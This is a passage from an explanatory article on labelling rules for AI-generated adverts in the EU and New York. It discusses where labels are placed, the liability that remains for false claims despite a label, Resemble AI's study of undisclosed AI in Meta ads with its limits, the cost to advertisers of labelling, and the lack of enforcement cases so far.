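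Where the label appears matters too. On other companies' websites, people can open a panel called "How this ad was made" from an icon or a three-dot menu. The European Commission does not accept disclosures that people can easily miss, such as those behind layers of menus. A panel that people have to open would probably not be enough for the Commission without a visible label, and would be hard to call "conspicuous" in New York.

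The website owner can do little to correct a missing label. Google tells publishers in *AI labeling regulations* (2026) that labels may appear on adverts from Google's advertisers, but that the products publishers use to sell their ad space have no labelling features.

### False claims with a label

An advertiser that labels an advert correctly can still be liable for the advert's claims. Suppose an AI-generated video shows a cleaning spray removing red wine from a white carpet in one wipe, when the real spray leaves a pink stain. A label tells viewers that nobody filmed the scene, but the advert still misleads them because they will expect the spray to work as demonstrated. If the spray did work that well, the company could still need a label in the EU because the scene never took place.

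In another advert, an invented woman says, "I've taken this sleep supplement for six weeks and now I fall asleep in ten minutes." The label corrects the impression that she is a real customer, but it is not evidence that the supplement works. Under the US FTC's rule on fake reviews, the label might help the company argue that it had not misrepresented her existence, but her six weeks of use would still be invented.

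Neither law treats a label as a defence to other claims. The Commission says that the disclosure duty does not permit misleading advertising, and New York's law leaves people's rights under other laws unchanged.

### Two disclosures among 3,379 files

Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated media, published a study of Facebook and Instagram adverts on 22 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company searched Meta's public advert archive for 509 companies in September and ran 37,768 images and videos through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those had any mention of AI in the accompanying text.

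The searches also found adverts by retailers, affiliates, creators and scammers who had used a company's name, so Resemble sorted the files by who ran them. About three quarters came from the companies' own pages. The brands were therefore probably responsible for many of the missing disclosures, though Resemble's total does not show which ones.

The study does not show that 3,377 adverts broke the law. Some of the flagged files may be genuine. If the detector was wrong about just 1% of the real images and videos, roughly 350 of the 3,379 would be mistakes. Resemble also has a commercial interest in finding a lot of undisclosed AI, and the report's last page advertises its products.

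Even a correctly flagged file may not need a label. Resemble found that 46% of the fakes it examined more closely showed a person, and New York's law could not apply to the rest. It may not cover all of the 46% either, because some of the people may have been recognisable. About 70% of the fakes looked like real photographs or footage, but the EU allows many realistic changes without a label, such as a new background behind a real product. Some fakes may also date from before 2 August. Resemble could not tell where most of the adverts had run, so some may never have reached New York or the EU.

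The count of two may also be too low, because it covers only the text of the adverts. It would miss a label inside a picture or one of Meta's own AI tags, which Meta updated in July (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*). However, Resemble checked only the images in its main collection, not the sound. In a separate set of adverts for betting, prediction market and crypto brands, it found 62 of 142 fakes from the audio alone.

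Resemble also checked 971 files for metadata showing where they came from and found none. This suggests that a platform or operator could not have relied on metadata to find unlabelled adverts in September. It does not prove that toolmakers had failed to mark the files, because a mark can take other forms, such as an invisible watermark, and older systems had until December to comply. Indicator, a publication that does not sell detection software, also found gaps in AI labelling when it audited three AI generators and five social media platforms in March 2026.

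Advertisers have a financial reason not to disclose AI use. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* that AI labels reduced the click-through rate of adverts by 31.5% in a study cited by the advertising trade body IAB. If an unlabelled advert would get 10,000 clicks worth $1 each, a reduction of that size would cost the advertiser $3,150, which is more than New York's penalty for a first violation but less than the penalty for a second.

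*Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2 December 2026) reported that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. If Facebook applied this to paid adverts, an advertiser that left out the label could lose viewers as well as risk a fine.

### No enforcement cases so far

As of early December 2026, neither New York nor any EU authority appears to have announced a case under these labelling rules. The rules are only a few months old, and the authorities face practical problems.

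In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will handle most cases against advertisers and affiliates. Only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU's AI Office can enforce the deepfake rule only when the same company made the model, made the AI system and used that system to make the deepfake. Anyone who believes a business has broken the rule can complain to a market surveillance authority, so the first case could start with a complaint from a competitor that labelled its own adverts.

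New York's law does not expressly let individuals or competitors sue. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* predicts that the state's attorney general or another state authority will enforce it. To collect the $1,000 penalty for a first violation, that authority would have to prove that the advertiser knew the performer was synthetic, which may require internal messages or the prompt.
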